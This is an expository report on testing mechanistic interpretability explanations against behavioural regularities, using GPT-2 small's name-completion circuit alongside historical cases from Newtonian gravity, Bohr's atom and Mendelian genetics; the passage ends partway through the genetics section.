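# Validating mechanistic interpretability explanations against behavioural regularities

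## Behavioural regularities and mechanistic explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Other researchers study networks only from the outside, by recording stable patterns in their outputs, much as a psychologist might study an animal.

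Mechanistic explanations and behavioural regularities should constrain each other. If an explanation implies outputs that the network does not give, some part of the explanation is wrong. A regularity that nobody can trace to a mechanism may stop holding without warning. How well either can check the other depends mostly on details of measurement, which are easiest to see in one small case.

GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. This report uses the shorter term "name completion".

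### From text to a prediction

GPT-2 small is a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token's identity and position. The lists then pass through twelve layers. Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them, so the list at each position is a running total. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, including these running totals. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

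Each layer contains twelve attention heads (144 in the whole model) and a small sub-network called an MLP that works on each position separately. An attention head moves information from some positions in the text to others. It computes a query, which is a list of numbers, for the receiving position, and a key for that position and every earlier one. The better a key fits the query, the more the head "attends" to that key's position and the more of its content the head copies. A head working at the final "to" can therefore copy information from "Mary", near the start of the sentence.

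After the last layer the network converts the running total at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The usual measure for name completion is the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

Zero is a tie. Because of the exponentials, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

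A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input or of the upcoming output. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that people use the word both for the pattern inside the network and for the property it represents. The confusion matters for testing because an experimenter who deletes a pattern of activation does not delete the property it represents. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task.

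### What counts as a regularity

A behavioural regularity is a stable, measurable pattern in a system's outputs across a stated range of inputs or training conditions. A proper description includes the pattern, the range and a measured rate, all of which are missing from the claim "GPT-2 small can work out who got the drink".

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, supplied all three. Their pattern was that the right name outscores the repeated one. Their range was the sentences a generator produces by filling fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the pattern held 99.3 per cent of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a similar rate. They generated another 100,000 prompts from fifteen template families, with the two names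 in either order, and counted 884 errors, a success rate of 99.1 per cent.

The figure is lower on other measures. Wang and colleagues also recorded the probability that the model assigns to the right name, which averages only 49 per cent because the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, had the model generate a continuation and counted a success only when the first word was exactly the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7 per cent of 300 prompts. This is consistent with the 99 per cent, because a prompt on which the model ranks "Mary" above "John" but some third word above both passes one test and fails the other.

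The range of prompts over which the regularity holds matters as much. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts used eight different objects. When they split the results by object, they found that the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody hands over "the keys", against 19 of the other 255. Over five fresh samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75 and 93 per cent. Researchers had treated the objects as interchangeable, and the average over all eight hid the fact that the regularity, on this stricter measure, mostly does not hold for "the keys".

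### The three-step explanation

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour in terms of internal parts, what each does, and how they are connected. Williams and colleagues take this notion from the philosophy of science, where it contrasts with a description that records a regularity without showing how it arises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would count against it.

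For name completion, Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small carries out a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They then described which heads are responsible. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the running total, which signals that the token has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal, and use it to change the queries of the Name Mover Heads in later layers, so that these attend less to either "John". The Name Mover Heads, also acting at "to", then attend mainly to "Mary", and they copy what they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what each Name Mover Head would write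 if it attended perfectly to a given name. For all three, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads provide a second route to the duplicate signal. A Previous Token Head marks the token after the first "John" as following "John", and an Induction Head at the second "John" finds that mark. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the scores of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that this may hedge against confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads do not normally bring the answer to the output. Surprisingly, they took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the ordinary Name Movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

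The heads match the algorithm's steps less closely than the numbering suggests. No class of heads produces a list of names. Duplicate Token Heads also respond to repeats in strings of random tokens, so they seem to detect repetition in general. The explanation also barely covers the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. The model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were disabled.

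### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, or the circuit it names, matches what the full network does. To measure it an experimenter runs the circuit with the other heads silenced. Wang and colleagues silenced a head by fixing its output at the average it gives on similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removes any information about who appears twice. (What such interventions can prove is a large question that needs its own treatment.) The simplest score is then a ratio:

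faithfulness = mean logit difference of the circuit / mean logit difference of the full model

In a later re-run on prompts of the original form, the margin between the two names averaged 3.484 for the full model and 3.119 for the circuit alone. The circuit therefore keeps about 90% of the full model's margin (3.119 / 3.484 = 0.895).

Other researchers use the name "faithfulness" for different quantities. Wang and colleagues reported a gap of 0.46 between the circuit's average and the model's average of 3.56, and concluded that the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance. Zhang and colleagues first subtract the score of an empty circuit, one with no components left, from both averages. On that measure the 26 heads score 0.956, or 0.644 if each silenced head gets its output from a single other prompt instead of an average. Scores can also exceed 1, as with a circuit found by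 automated search that scored 1.167 because it separates the names more widely than the model does, which is also a mismatch. A faithfulness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and the method of silencing.

Even with those settled, a high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it averages over prompts that the model mostly gets right. Zhang and colleagues found that on the 884 prompts where GPT-2 small picks the wrong name, the circuit that scored 0.956 picked the same wrong name only 15.2 per cent of the time. The circuit arguably does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem with a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they published. But when they knocked out matching parts of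 the small circuit and the full model, the behaviour of the two diverged much more readily than it did with the published circuit.

### Three questions about one behaviour

A claim to have explained name completion conflates three questions: whether the regularity holds, whether the proposed mechanism produces it, and whether we can predict from the mechanism where the regularity will stop holding.

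Counting a model's outputs can show whether a regularity holds, but not what produces it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five other models of the same architecture, which differ from one another only in the random numbers used in training. All six complete the names correctly between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent of the time. He and colleagues ran each model on one prompt while replacing the outputs of chosen heads, at the last token, with the outputs those heads give on a second prompt with a different answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that would make the model switch to the second answer more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the others needed two, so the six models do not all use the same circuit despite their nearly identical success rates. These head counts are far below 26 because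 they include only the heads that suffice to carry the answer at the last step, and leave out those that work it out earlier.

The trouble with "the keys" is the reverse case, in which the regularity was real and repeatable but the first proposed mechanism failed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, here 24,576. One feature, labelled "cryptographic keys" in the catalogue, was on average 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. This suggested that the model failed because it was representing the wrong sense of "keys". Removing the feature should then have raised accuracy on those prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. In four of five samples of prompts, a different feature ranked first. The feature they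 had first suspected did not cause the failures, or at least not on its own.

The most important practical question is where the regularity will stop. Sharkey and colleagues hold that someone understands a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The three-step algorithm does yield predictions beyond the original templates. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a harder variant in which Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and Lauren and Isaac then give somebody a necklace. Discarding the repeated names leaves Lucas, which is the right answer. But if "Mary had a good day" is inserted in the middle of the sentence about John and Mary, both names occur twice, so the second step discards both and the algorithm has nothing to output.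 GPT-2 small still scores the right name above the wrong one on roughly three quarters of such prompts, so the explanation as stated puts the boundary in the wrong place, an error that its faithfulness of 0.895 on the original prompts did not reveal.

### No answer key

Researchers can't check an explanation of GPT-2 small against source code, as they could if people had written the model line by line, because training produced its parameters without any commentary on them. They can still learn a good deal about a small model by brute force. He et al. tested all 16,384 combinations of the fourteen most influential heads in each of their six models on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which showed exactly which combinations carry the answer on those prompts. They point out that no such table of results exists for a model in actual use. Even a complete table would show only which heads matter, not what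 each one does.

Published explanations are an unreliable answer key for grading new ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an automated system to work out the roles of attention heads and graded it against human experts' published explanations. One disagreement concerned a head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, which earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token" head in the name-completion circuit. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in 42 per cent of cases. If they had relied on the label, they would have counted the system's disagreement with it as an error.

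An explanation therefore needs independent validation, which means a test that it would probably fail if it were false and that does not share the errors of the method that produced it. Measuring the 26-head circuit again with the same templates and the same way of silencing heads is a weak test, because a mistake in either would affect both measurements.

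## How physical laws and theories confirmed and corrected each other

In both astronomy and atomic physics, scientists found a regularity long before they could explain it. Johannes Kepler found three laws of planetary motion in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton explained them in 1687 with a law of gravity. Johann Balmer found a formula for the light that hydrogen emits in 1885, and Niels Bohr explained it in 1913 with a model of the atom. Both explanations implied that Kepler's laws and Balmer's formula were slightly inexact, and physicists learned more from the discrepancies than from the initial agreement.

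### Kepler's laws

Kepler worked from the records of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who had measured the positions of the planets with unusual accuracy. He found three regularities:

1. Each planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus (one of two points on the long axis, on either side of the centre).
2. The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun.
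3. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun.

Kepler's laws describe the paths of the planets without mentioning masses or forces, as Richard Healey points out in *How Quantum Theory Helps us Explain*. Brahe's data did not single out these laws. In *Closing the Loop*, the philosopher George Smith lists seven methods of calculating orbits that Newton knew by 1680. All seven used ellipses, but only two used Kepler's area law. The seven methods were about equally accurate, placing the planets to within roughly five arcminutes, about a sixth of the Moon's apparent width. Even the ellipse was hard to tell from other ovals, because Mercury's orbit, the most elongated planetary orbit then known, is only two per cent narrower than it is long.

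### From the laws to a force

The orbits are so nearly circular that the third law leads to the force in a few lines. A planet at distance r with period T moves at speed 2πr/T, and anything moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at its speed squared divided by r:

acceleration = (2πr/T)² / r = 4π²r / T²

By the third law T² = Cr³, where C is the same for every planet. Substituting for T² gives

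acceleration = 4π² / (Cr²)

The acceleration is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its acceleration towards the Sun is about 1/27 of the Earth's.

This argument compares one planet with another. Newton had a second and more precise one that needs only a single planet. Each time a planet goes round, its distance from the Sun swings from a maximum, called the aphelion, to a minimum and back. How far round the planet gets during one swing depends on how the force changes with distance. Newton proved that if the force varies as r to the power p, and the orbit is nearly circular, then

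angle from one aphelion to the next = 360° / √(3 + p)

For an inverse-square force, the exponent p is −2 and the angle from one aphelion to the next is exactly 360 degrees, so the aphelion stays where it is. If p were −2.01, the angle would be 361.8 degrees. The orbit would slowly turn, and after a hundred revolutions the aphelion would be on the opposite side of the Sun. Astronomers had seen no such shift. If the aphelion shifts by less than one degree in a hundred revolutions, the exponent is within about 0.00006 of −2.

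Smith stresses that both arguments tolerate small errors, so if the aphelion is very nearly fixed, the force is very nearly inverse-square. The ellipse doesn't support this kind of inference, and Newton, unlike modern textbooks, never derived the inverse-square law from it. A force that grows in proportion to distance also produces an ellipse, but with the attracting body at the centre instead of at a focus. In a nearly circular orbit those two points almost coincide, so someone who knows only that the path is roughly an ellipse can't tell these two very different forces apart.

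### How Newton's theory corrected the laws

The calculation from the third law assumed that the Sun stays still. But on Newton's theory a planet pulls the Sun as hard as the Sun pulls the planet, and both circle their common centre of gravity. If their masses are M and m and they are a distance r apart, the planet's circle has a radius of rM/(M + m), slightly less than r. The Sun's gravity accelerates the planet by GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant. Setting this equal to the acceleration needed for the smaller circle gives a corrected third law:

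r³ / T² = G(M + m) / 4π²

The right-hand side now depends on the sum of the two masses, so it differs from planet to planet. Jupiter has about 1/1047 of the Sun's mass, so its value of r³/T² should be about one part in a thousand higher than that of a very light planet. At the same distance, a very light planet's year would be about two days longer than Jupiter's 4,333 days. Astronomers of Newton's time did not know the planets' distances well enough to detect the difference.

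The planets also attract one another, so they don't follow the other two laws exactly. In a paragraph written soon after December 1684 but not published until 1893, Newton said that the planets neither move exactly in ellipses nor follow the same orbit twice. He doubted that any human mind could work out all their motions at once.

### Duhem's objection

Newton claimed to have deduced the law of gravity from the observed motions. Pierre Duhem, an early twentieth-century French physicist and philosopher, objected that this was impossible. If the law of gravity is true, Kepler's laws are false, and nobody can validly deduce a theory from premises it contradicts. Duhem also argued that measurements are always approximate, so other laws will always fit them as well as the chosen one does. The seven methods of calculating orbits lend this argument some support.

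Smith replies that Newton's strict deduction was more modest. The planets had swept out very nearly equal areas in equal times from the 1580s to the 1680s, so the force on them had pointed very nearly towards the Sun over that century. This approximate conclusion does not contradict the approximate premise it was drawn from. Newton then took a separate step to an exact and universal law, which he did not present as a deduction. Under his rules of reasoning, investigators should treat a law reached by induction as exactly or very nearly true until new phenomena require a change. This removes the contradiction, but it also means Duhem was right that the data did not compel anyone to accept the exact law.

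Smith argues for treating the law as exact because an exact law specifies the conditions in which Kepler's laws would hold perfectly, namely a single planet with no other forces acting on it. Any systematic departure from Kepler's laws must then come from something the astronomer left out, such as another body or uneven density in a body. A formula merely fitted to the data gives no such guidance, since a departure from it may only mean that the formula was a poor choice.

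A defender of the theory could explain away any discrepancy by inventing an invisible mass. Smith therefore requires the proposed source of a discrepancy to be "robust", meaning that it must have other effects that astronomers can look for. Once they have confirmed the source, they include it in the next calculation, find a smaller discrepancy, and start again. On his account, this loop was the real test of Newton's theory. A discrepancy alone did not refute the theory, but it eventually would if astronomers could not find a robust source for it.

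### Jupiter and Saturn

By the 1720s astronomers knew that Jupiter and Saturn were departing from their expected motions over a period much longer than the roughly nineteen years Newton had proposed. In the 1740s Leonhard Euler calculated the effect of their mutual attraction to a first approximation, but his result was far from the observed motions. Pierre-Simon Laplace solved the problem in 1785 by carrying the approximation further.

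The geometry of the orbits is part of the answer. Jupiter overtakes Saturn about every twenty years, while Saturn goes a little more than two-thirds of the way round its orbit. If the orbits were circles with the same centre, the pull before each meeting would cancel the pull after it. Because they have different centres, each meeting leaves a small net effect that depends on where it happens. After three meetings, or about sixty years, the planets meet only about 8 degrees further on. The small effects therefore add up for centuries before the meeting places have moved far enough to reverse them. The pattern repeats once the meeting places have shifted by 120 degrees, which takes about fifteen rounds of sixty years, or nearly 900 years. At its peak, the effect displaces Saturn by 60 arcminutes, twice the apparent width of the Moon, and Jupiter by almost half as much.

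Laplace explained the drift without adding a new body or an adjustable force. He discovered that the shapes and orientations of the two orbits, which astronomers had known at least roughly since Ptolemy in the second century, had an effect that nobody had noticed. His solution also implied when the drift would next reach its maximum and begin to reverse, which later observers could check.

The discovery of Neptune is more famous but less typical. By the 1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from its calculated position. Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams independently worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune there. Both men had greatly overestimated its mass and the elongation of its orbit, so the discrepancy alone did not determine its source. The planet's visible disc, along with further effects such as small disturbances in Saturn's motion, established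 Neptune as the source.

Smith's best example concerns the Moon. In 1919 Ernest Brown completed a theory of its motion with more than 1,400 gravitational terms, but he had to add one arbitrary term to make the theory fit the observations. Without that term, the Moon strayed from its predicted position by up to 15 arcseconds, in a wave about 225 years long. Either an unknown force was acting on the Moon, or the Earth, whose rotation astronomers used as their clock, was turning unevenly. A faulty clock would produce the same wave in the apparent motion of every other body, in proportion to its speed. Mercury's wave should be about a third as large as the Moon's. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones found the wave in the records of Mercury, Venus and the Sun. Smith argues that this supported the theory better than a perfect fit in 1919 would have done, because astronomers adjust orbits and masses to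 match observations, and a perfect fit might have come partly from those adjustments. That seems right, because a wave of a few arcseconds would hardly have shown up in several bodies at once if many of the terms astronomers had subtracted first were wrong.

### Mercury's perihelion

Astronomers failed to find the source of one discrepancy, in the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun because the other planets disturb the orbit. In 1859 Leverrier found that it was moving about 38 arcseconds per century faster than the planets' effect could explain. In Simon Newcomb's 1895 figures, the observed motion was 575.1 arcseconds per century relative to the stars and the effect of the other planets was 531.7, a difference of 43.4 with an uncertainty of about 2.

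Astronomers looked for a source in the usual places, proposing a small planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, or an uneven distribution of mass in the Sun. Newcomb reviewed the more plausible suggestions and rejected them all, often because the same cause would have disturbed Venus, the Earth or Mars too much to fit the observations. A Sun uneven enough to explain Mercury's motion would have been visibly out of round, and measurements showed that it was not.

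The remaining explanation was Asaph Hall's 1894 proposal that gravity does not follow the inverse-square law exactly. Newcomb used an exponent of −2.0000001612 to correct his tables. By Newton's formula, this exponent advances Mercury's perihelion by 0.1045 arcseconds per revolution, or 43.4 arcseconds over the roughly 415 revolutions Mercury makes in a century. But by 1903 Brown had shown that the Moon's motion ruled out such a large change in the exponent.

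In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated the missing 43 arcseconds from his new theory of gravity, general relativity. He already knew the number, and an earlier version of the theory had given him only 18 for Mercury. However, the final theory contains no quantity he could have tuned to fit. Its predictions for the other planets also differ from those of Newcomb's altered exponent, as modern figures collected by Smith show.

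| Perihelion advance, arcseconds per century | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed excess over Newton's theory | 43.11 ± 0.45 | 8.4 ± 4.8 | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 1.36 |
| Newcomb's altered exponent | 43.37 | 16.98 | 10.45 | 5.55 |
| General relativity | 42.98 | 8.61 | 3.84 | 1.35 |

The data available in 1915 included Newcomb's value for Mars, 9.0 ± 3.8, which fit the altered exponent better than it fit general relativity. Einstein suspected that only the figure for Mercury was reliable and left the matter to the astronomers, who later showed that he was right.

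Einstein used a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds that remains only after subtracting 531.7 arcseconds calculated from Newton's theory. He could rely on that calculation because he had required his own theory to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak, which leaves the effects of the other planets practically unchanged. The discrepancy was therefore evidence against Newton's law as an exact law, but supported it as an approximation. Under Einstein's theory, Neptune still disturbs Uranus, and the arrangement of Jupiter's and Saturn's orbits still produces their 900-year cycle.

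Astronomers could not tell in advance that Mercury's discrepancy was the important one. In the 1740s, Newton's theory seemed to yield only half the motion of the Moon's orbit. Alexis Clairaut added a term to the law of gravity, then found that the error came from the approximate mathematics. Newcomb's 1895 list also included an anomaly in Venus's orbit of three times its probable error, which led the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys to question general relativity. The anomaly disappeared when R. L. Duncombe recalculated the orbit in the 1950s. Mercury's discrepancy took 56 years to become evidence for a new theory, partly because astronomers first had to rule out ordinary explanations like these.

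### Balmer's formula and Bohr's atom

When an electric current passes through hydrogen in a glass tube, the gas emits light at a few sharply defined wavelengths, called spectral lines. Balmer found that a simple formula fits the visible ones. In terms of frequency it is

frequency = R (1/2² − 1/n²), with n = 3, 4, 5, …

where R has the measured value 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. For n = 3 this gives the red line of hydrogen, at a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. The formula is very accurate, but Balmer could not explain why whole numbers should come into it.

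Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, started from Ernest Rutherford's picture of the atom, in which electrons move around a small, heavy nucleus. Bohr assumed that hydrogen's one electron can circle only in certain orbits and that, contrary to the electrical theory of the time, it gives off no light while it stays in one. When the electron drops to a lower orbit, it emits light whose frequency is the energy lost divided by Planck's constant.

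To find the permitted orbits, Bohr set the energy W needed to pull the electron out of the atom equal to nh/2 times the number of revolutions per second, where n is a whole number. In a later paper, *On the quantum theory of radiation and the structure of the atom*, he noted that for circular orbits this is the same as allowing the electron's angular momentum only certain evenly spaced values. Electrical attraction is also an inverse-square force, so Kepler's third law applies to the electron and supplies a second relation between W and the rate of revolution. The two together give

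W = 2π²me⁴ / (h²n²)

where m and e are the electron's mass and charge. The frequency of the light from a drop to the second orbit is the difference between two such energies divided by h:

frequency = (2π²me⁴ / h³) (1/2² − 1/n²)

This is Balmer's formula, except that R is now a number that anyone can calculate from measurements that have nothing to do with hydrogen's spectrum. Bohr took e = 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, e/m = 5.31 × 10¹⁷ and h = 6.5 × 10⁻²⁷, in the units of the day. Then m is 8.85 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and

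R = 19.74 × (8.85 × 10⁻²⁸) × (4.88 × 10⁻³⁸) / (2.75 × 10⁻⁷⁹) = 3.1 × 10¹⁵

The result is about 6 per cent below the measured value. Bohr attributed the gap to errors in the constants, which was reasonable, since a 1 per cent error in h changes the answer by 3 per cent and a 1 per cent error in e changes it by 5 per cent. Modern values of the constants give 3.29 × 10¹⁵. But the uncertainty in the constants also made the test fairly weak, because a theory that was wrong by a few per cent would have passed too.

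Bohr's model also explained why fewer lines of Balmer's series appeared in the laboratory than in the sky. Astronomers had seen 33 lines in the light of some celestial bodies, but nobody had produced more than 12 in a vacuum tube. In the model, the diameter of the electron's nth orbit grows as n². By Bohr's estimate, the twelfth orbit is as wide as the average gap between molecules in a gas at a pressure of 7 millimetres of mercury, and the thirty-third is as wide as the gap at about 0.02 millimetres. The higher lines therefore require an extremely thin gas, and a large volume of it to be bright enough to see.

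### The Pickering lines

In the 1890s Edward Pickering of Harvard College Observatory published a further series of lines from the star ζ Puppis. The American Institute of Physics history *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model* credits their discovery to his colleague Williamina Fleming. The lines fit Balmer's formula if n takes the values 3½, 4½, 5½ and so on. Bohr recalled in *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913) that astronomers attributed the lines to hydrogen because of this simple relation. In 1912 the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced the same lines in a tube of mixed hydrogen and helium, but not in hydrogen alone.

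Bohr's theory had no place for half-numbered orbits. He proposed instead that the lines came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. The helium nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, which multiplies every energy by four. For drops to the fourth orbit from a higher orbit k, the formula becomes

frequency = 4R (1/4² − 1/k²) = R (1/2² − 1/(k/2)²)

Odd values of k make k/2 a half-integer and give the puzzling lines, while even values give the lines of Balmer's own series. The two attributions lead to the same arithmetic, so the pattern that had convinced astronomers fits hydrogen and helium equally well.

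Close numerical agreement was not enough to settle such questions. In 1912 John Nicholson had attributed unidentified lines from nebulae and the Sun's corona to unknown elements, and Bohr called the agreement excellent. Physicists later traced the lines to familiar elements, including oxygen and iron. Bohr's proposal was easier to check because physicists could test it on a tube of helium. Evan Evans, working in Rutherford's laboratory, soon observed the strongest of Fowler's lines in helium that gave no visible hydrogen lines.

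Fowler then objected that Bohr's theory required the constant in the helium formula to be exactly four times the one for hydrogen, but the measured ratio was 4.0016. The difference shifts a line near 4,686 ångströms (468.6 nanometres) by about 2 ångströms, too much to be an error from Fowler's instruments. Older data could not have exposed the problem. According to AIP, Pickering's 1897 wavelengths would have given a ratio of 4.0010 or 4.0001, depending on which of his two sets of figures one used.

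In his July paper Bohr had treated the electron's mass as negligible compared with that of the nucleus "for simplicity". He now dropped this assumption. Like the Sun and Jupiter, the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of gravity. To allow for this one replaces the electron's mass m with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. The correction is larger for hydrogen, whose nucleus is lighter, so the ratio becomes

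ratio = 4 × (1 + m/M of hydrogen) / (1 + m/M of helium)

The hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron and the helium nucleus about 7,294 times, which gives

ratio = 4 × 1.000545 / 1.000137 = 4.0016

Bohr published his reply on 23 October 1913, three months after the original paper, according to Kragh's (2022) edition of Bohr's papers, *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*. Fowler acknowledged the agreement.

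This was a far more severe test than the calculation of R. Errors in the measured charge of the electron and Planck's constant had left room for a 6 per cent mismatch in R, but both constants cancel out of the ratio. The ratio depends only on masses that physicists had measured in other ways, so Bohr had nothing to adjust. The ratio can also be used to work out how heavy the hydrogen nucleus is. If Fowler's 4.0016 is correct and a helium nucleus is four times as heavy as a hydrogen nucleus, the hydrogen nucleus must be about 1,875 times as heavy as the electron, which is within about 2 per cent of the modern figure.

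When Einstein heard of the result at a conference in 1913, he reportedly said that Bohr's theory "must then be right", but the result supported only part of the theory. The ratio had confirmed the energies and their dependence on the mass of the nucleus, and quantum mechanics kept both. Kragh points out that the quantum mechanics of the 1920s grew out of Bohr's theory by rejecting some of its essential elements, including the idea that electrons move in definite orbits.

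### What the two cases share

Newton's and Bohr's theories each explained a regularity and predicted small departures from it, and those departures provided the hardest tests of each theory. In both cases, one correction came from the motion of a central body that the simplest calculation treats as fixed. Physicists resolved Bohr's departure in three months because they needed only one line of algebra and better wavelengths than Pickering's. Newton's took more than two centuries because each time astronomers found one source, they found a smaller discrepancy behind it. Later physicists replaced Newton's gravitational force with curved space-time and gave up Bohr's orbits, but Jupiter's year is still about two days shorter than Kepler's third law predicts, and the ratio for helium is still 4.0016 rather than 4.

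## Heredity and perception: mechanisms inferred from behaviour, then observed

Physicists could not observe Newton's force or Bohr's orbits directly, so they judged both theories by their consequences, such as the small correction to Kepler's third law. In heredity, vision and hearing, however, researchers inferred a mechanism from outward regularities, and others later looked for it inside the organism. They found the proposed mechanisms of heredity and of faint vision, with some corrections. They found the proposed mechanism of hearing in owls, but apparently not in rodents.

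### Mendel's ratios and the chromosomes

In the 1860s Gregor Mendel crossed varieties of peas that differed in a visible character, such as round or wrinkled seeds. The hybrids all resembled one parent. When he bred them together, the other parent's character returned in about a quarter of the offspring, a ratio of 3 to 1.

Morgan and Bridges (1916), in *Sex-linked Inheritance in Drosophila*, argue that the ratio matters less than its cause, which they call segregation. A plant has two factors (now called genes) for each character, one from each parent, and passes on only one of them. If R is the factor for round seeds and r the factor for wrinkled ones, half of a hybrid's germ cells carry R and half carry r. Crossing two hybrids therefore gives

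1/4 RR + 1/2 Rr + 1/4 rr

Three-quarters of the seeds are round because R is dominant, so one copy is enough to make a seed round. Wrinkling is recessive and appears only in rr seeds.

Mendel also found that different pairs of factors sort independently. With two pairs, the fraction of offspring showing both dominant characters is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and the four combinations of characters appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1.

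In 1902 Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton connected these factors with chromosomes, the threadlike bodies visible in dividing cells. Like the factors, chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent, and the pairs separate when germ cells form. Sturtevant (1913), in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in Drosophila*, credits Sutton with first pointing out the full parallel. According to the textbook *Heredity and Development*, most breeders were unconvinced. Their doubt was somewhat reasonable, since two processes can follow the same pattern without one causing the other.

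But one consequence of the chromosome theory conflicted with Mendel's second rule. An organism has far more heritable characters than chromosomes, so many factors must share a chromosome and should tend to be inherited together. Breeders first reported this tendency, called linkage, in 1906. The most extensive evidence came from the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues bred at Columbia University. By 1916 they had studied the linkage of more than a hundred characters, all of which fell into four groups. Characters in different groups sorted independently, as Mendel's rule required, while those in the same group tended to stay together.

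The fly has four pairs of chromosomes, matching its four linkage groups. This match is better evidence than Sutton's parallel because it could easily have failed. Morgan's team counted the linkage groups by breeding flies and the chromosomes by looking through a microscope, and a fifth linkage group would have had no matching chromosome pair. Segregation still held without restriction, but independent assortment held only for factors on different chromosomes.

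### Sturtevant's map

Linked characters are sometimes inherited separately, which is easiest to see with the X chromosome. A female fly has two X chromosomes, while a male has one X and one Y. A son gets his only X from his mother, so he shows the effect of every factor on it, recessive or not.

When a female inherits the factors for a yellow body and white eyes on one X, and the normal factors on the other, most of her sons have both unusual characters or neither, and about one in a hundred has only one. Morgan and Bridges explain that the two X chromosomes sometimes exchange corresponding pieces, which is called crossing-over. The proportion of exchanges is the same when the female gets the yellow factor from one parent and the white factor from the other, although most of her sons then have exactly one of the two characters. The factors therefore usually stay with whatever is on the same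 chromosome, and those for yellow and white have no special affinity for each other.

Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, used these exchanges to work out the order of the factors. If a break can occur anywhere along a chromosome, it is more likely to fall between two factors that are far apart. He proposed a unit of distance equal to 1 per cent of crossing-over, according to the biographical memoir *Alfred Henry Sturtevant*.

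The idea is testable because distances along a line add up. If factors A and B are 5 units apart and B and C are 3 units apart, A and C must be either 8 or 2 units apart, depending on whether C lies beyond B or between A and B. A value of 6 would have counted against the theory. Sturtevant placed six factors in a single line. Over long distances the measured percentages fall short of the sum, because a second exchange between the same two factors puts them back together and a breeder counts no exchange. Morgan and Bridges put double exchanges at no more than about 10 per cent of cases over the whole X chromosome.

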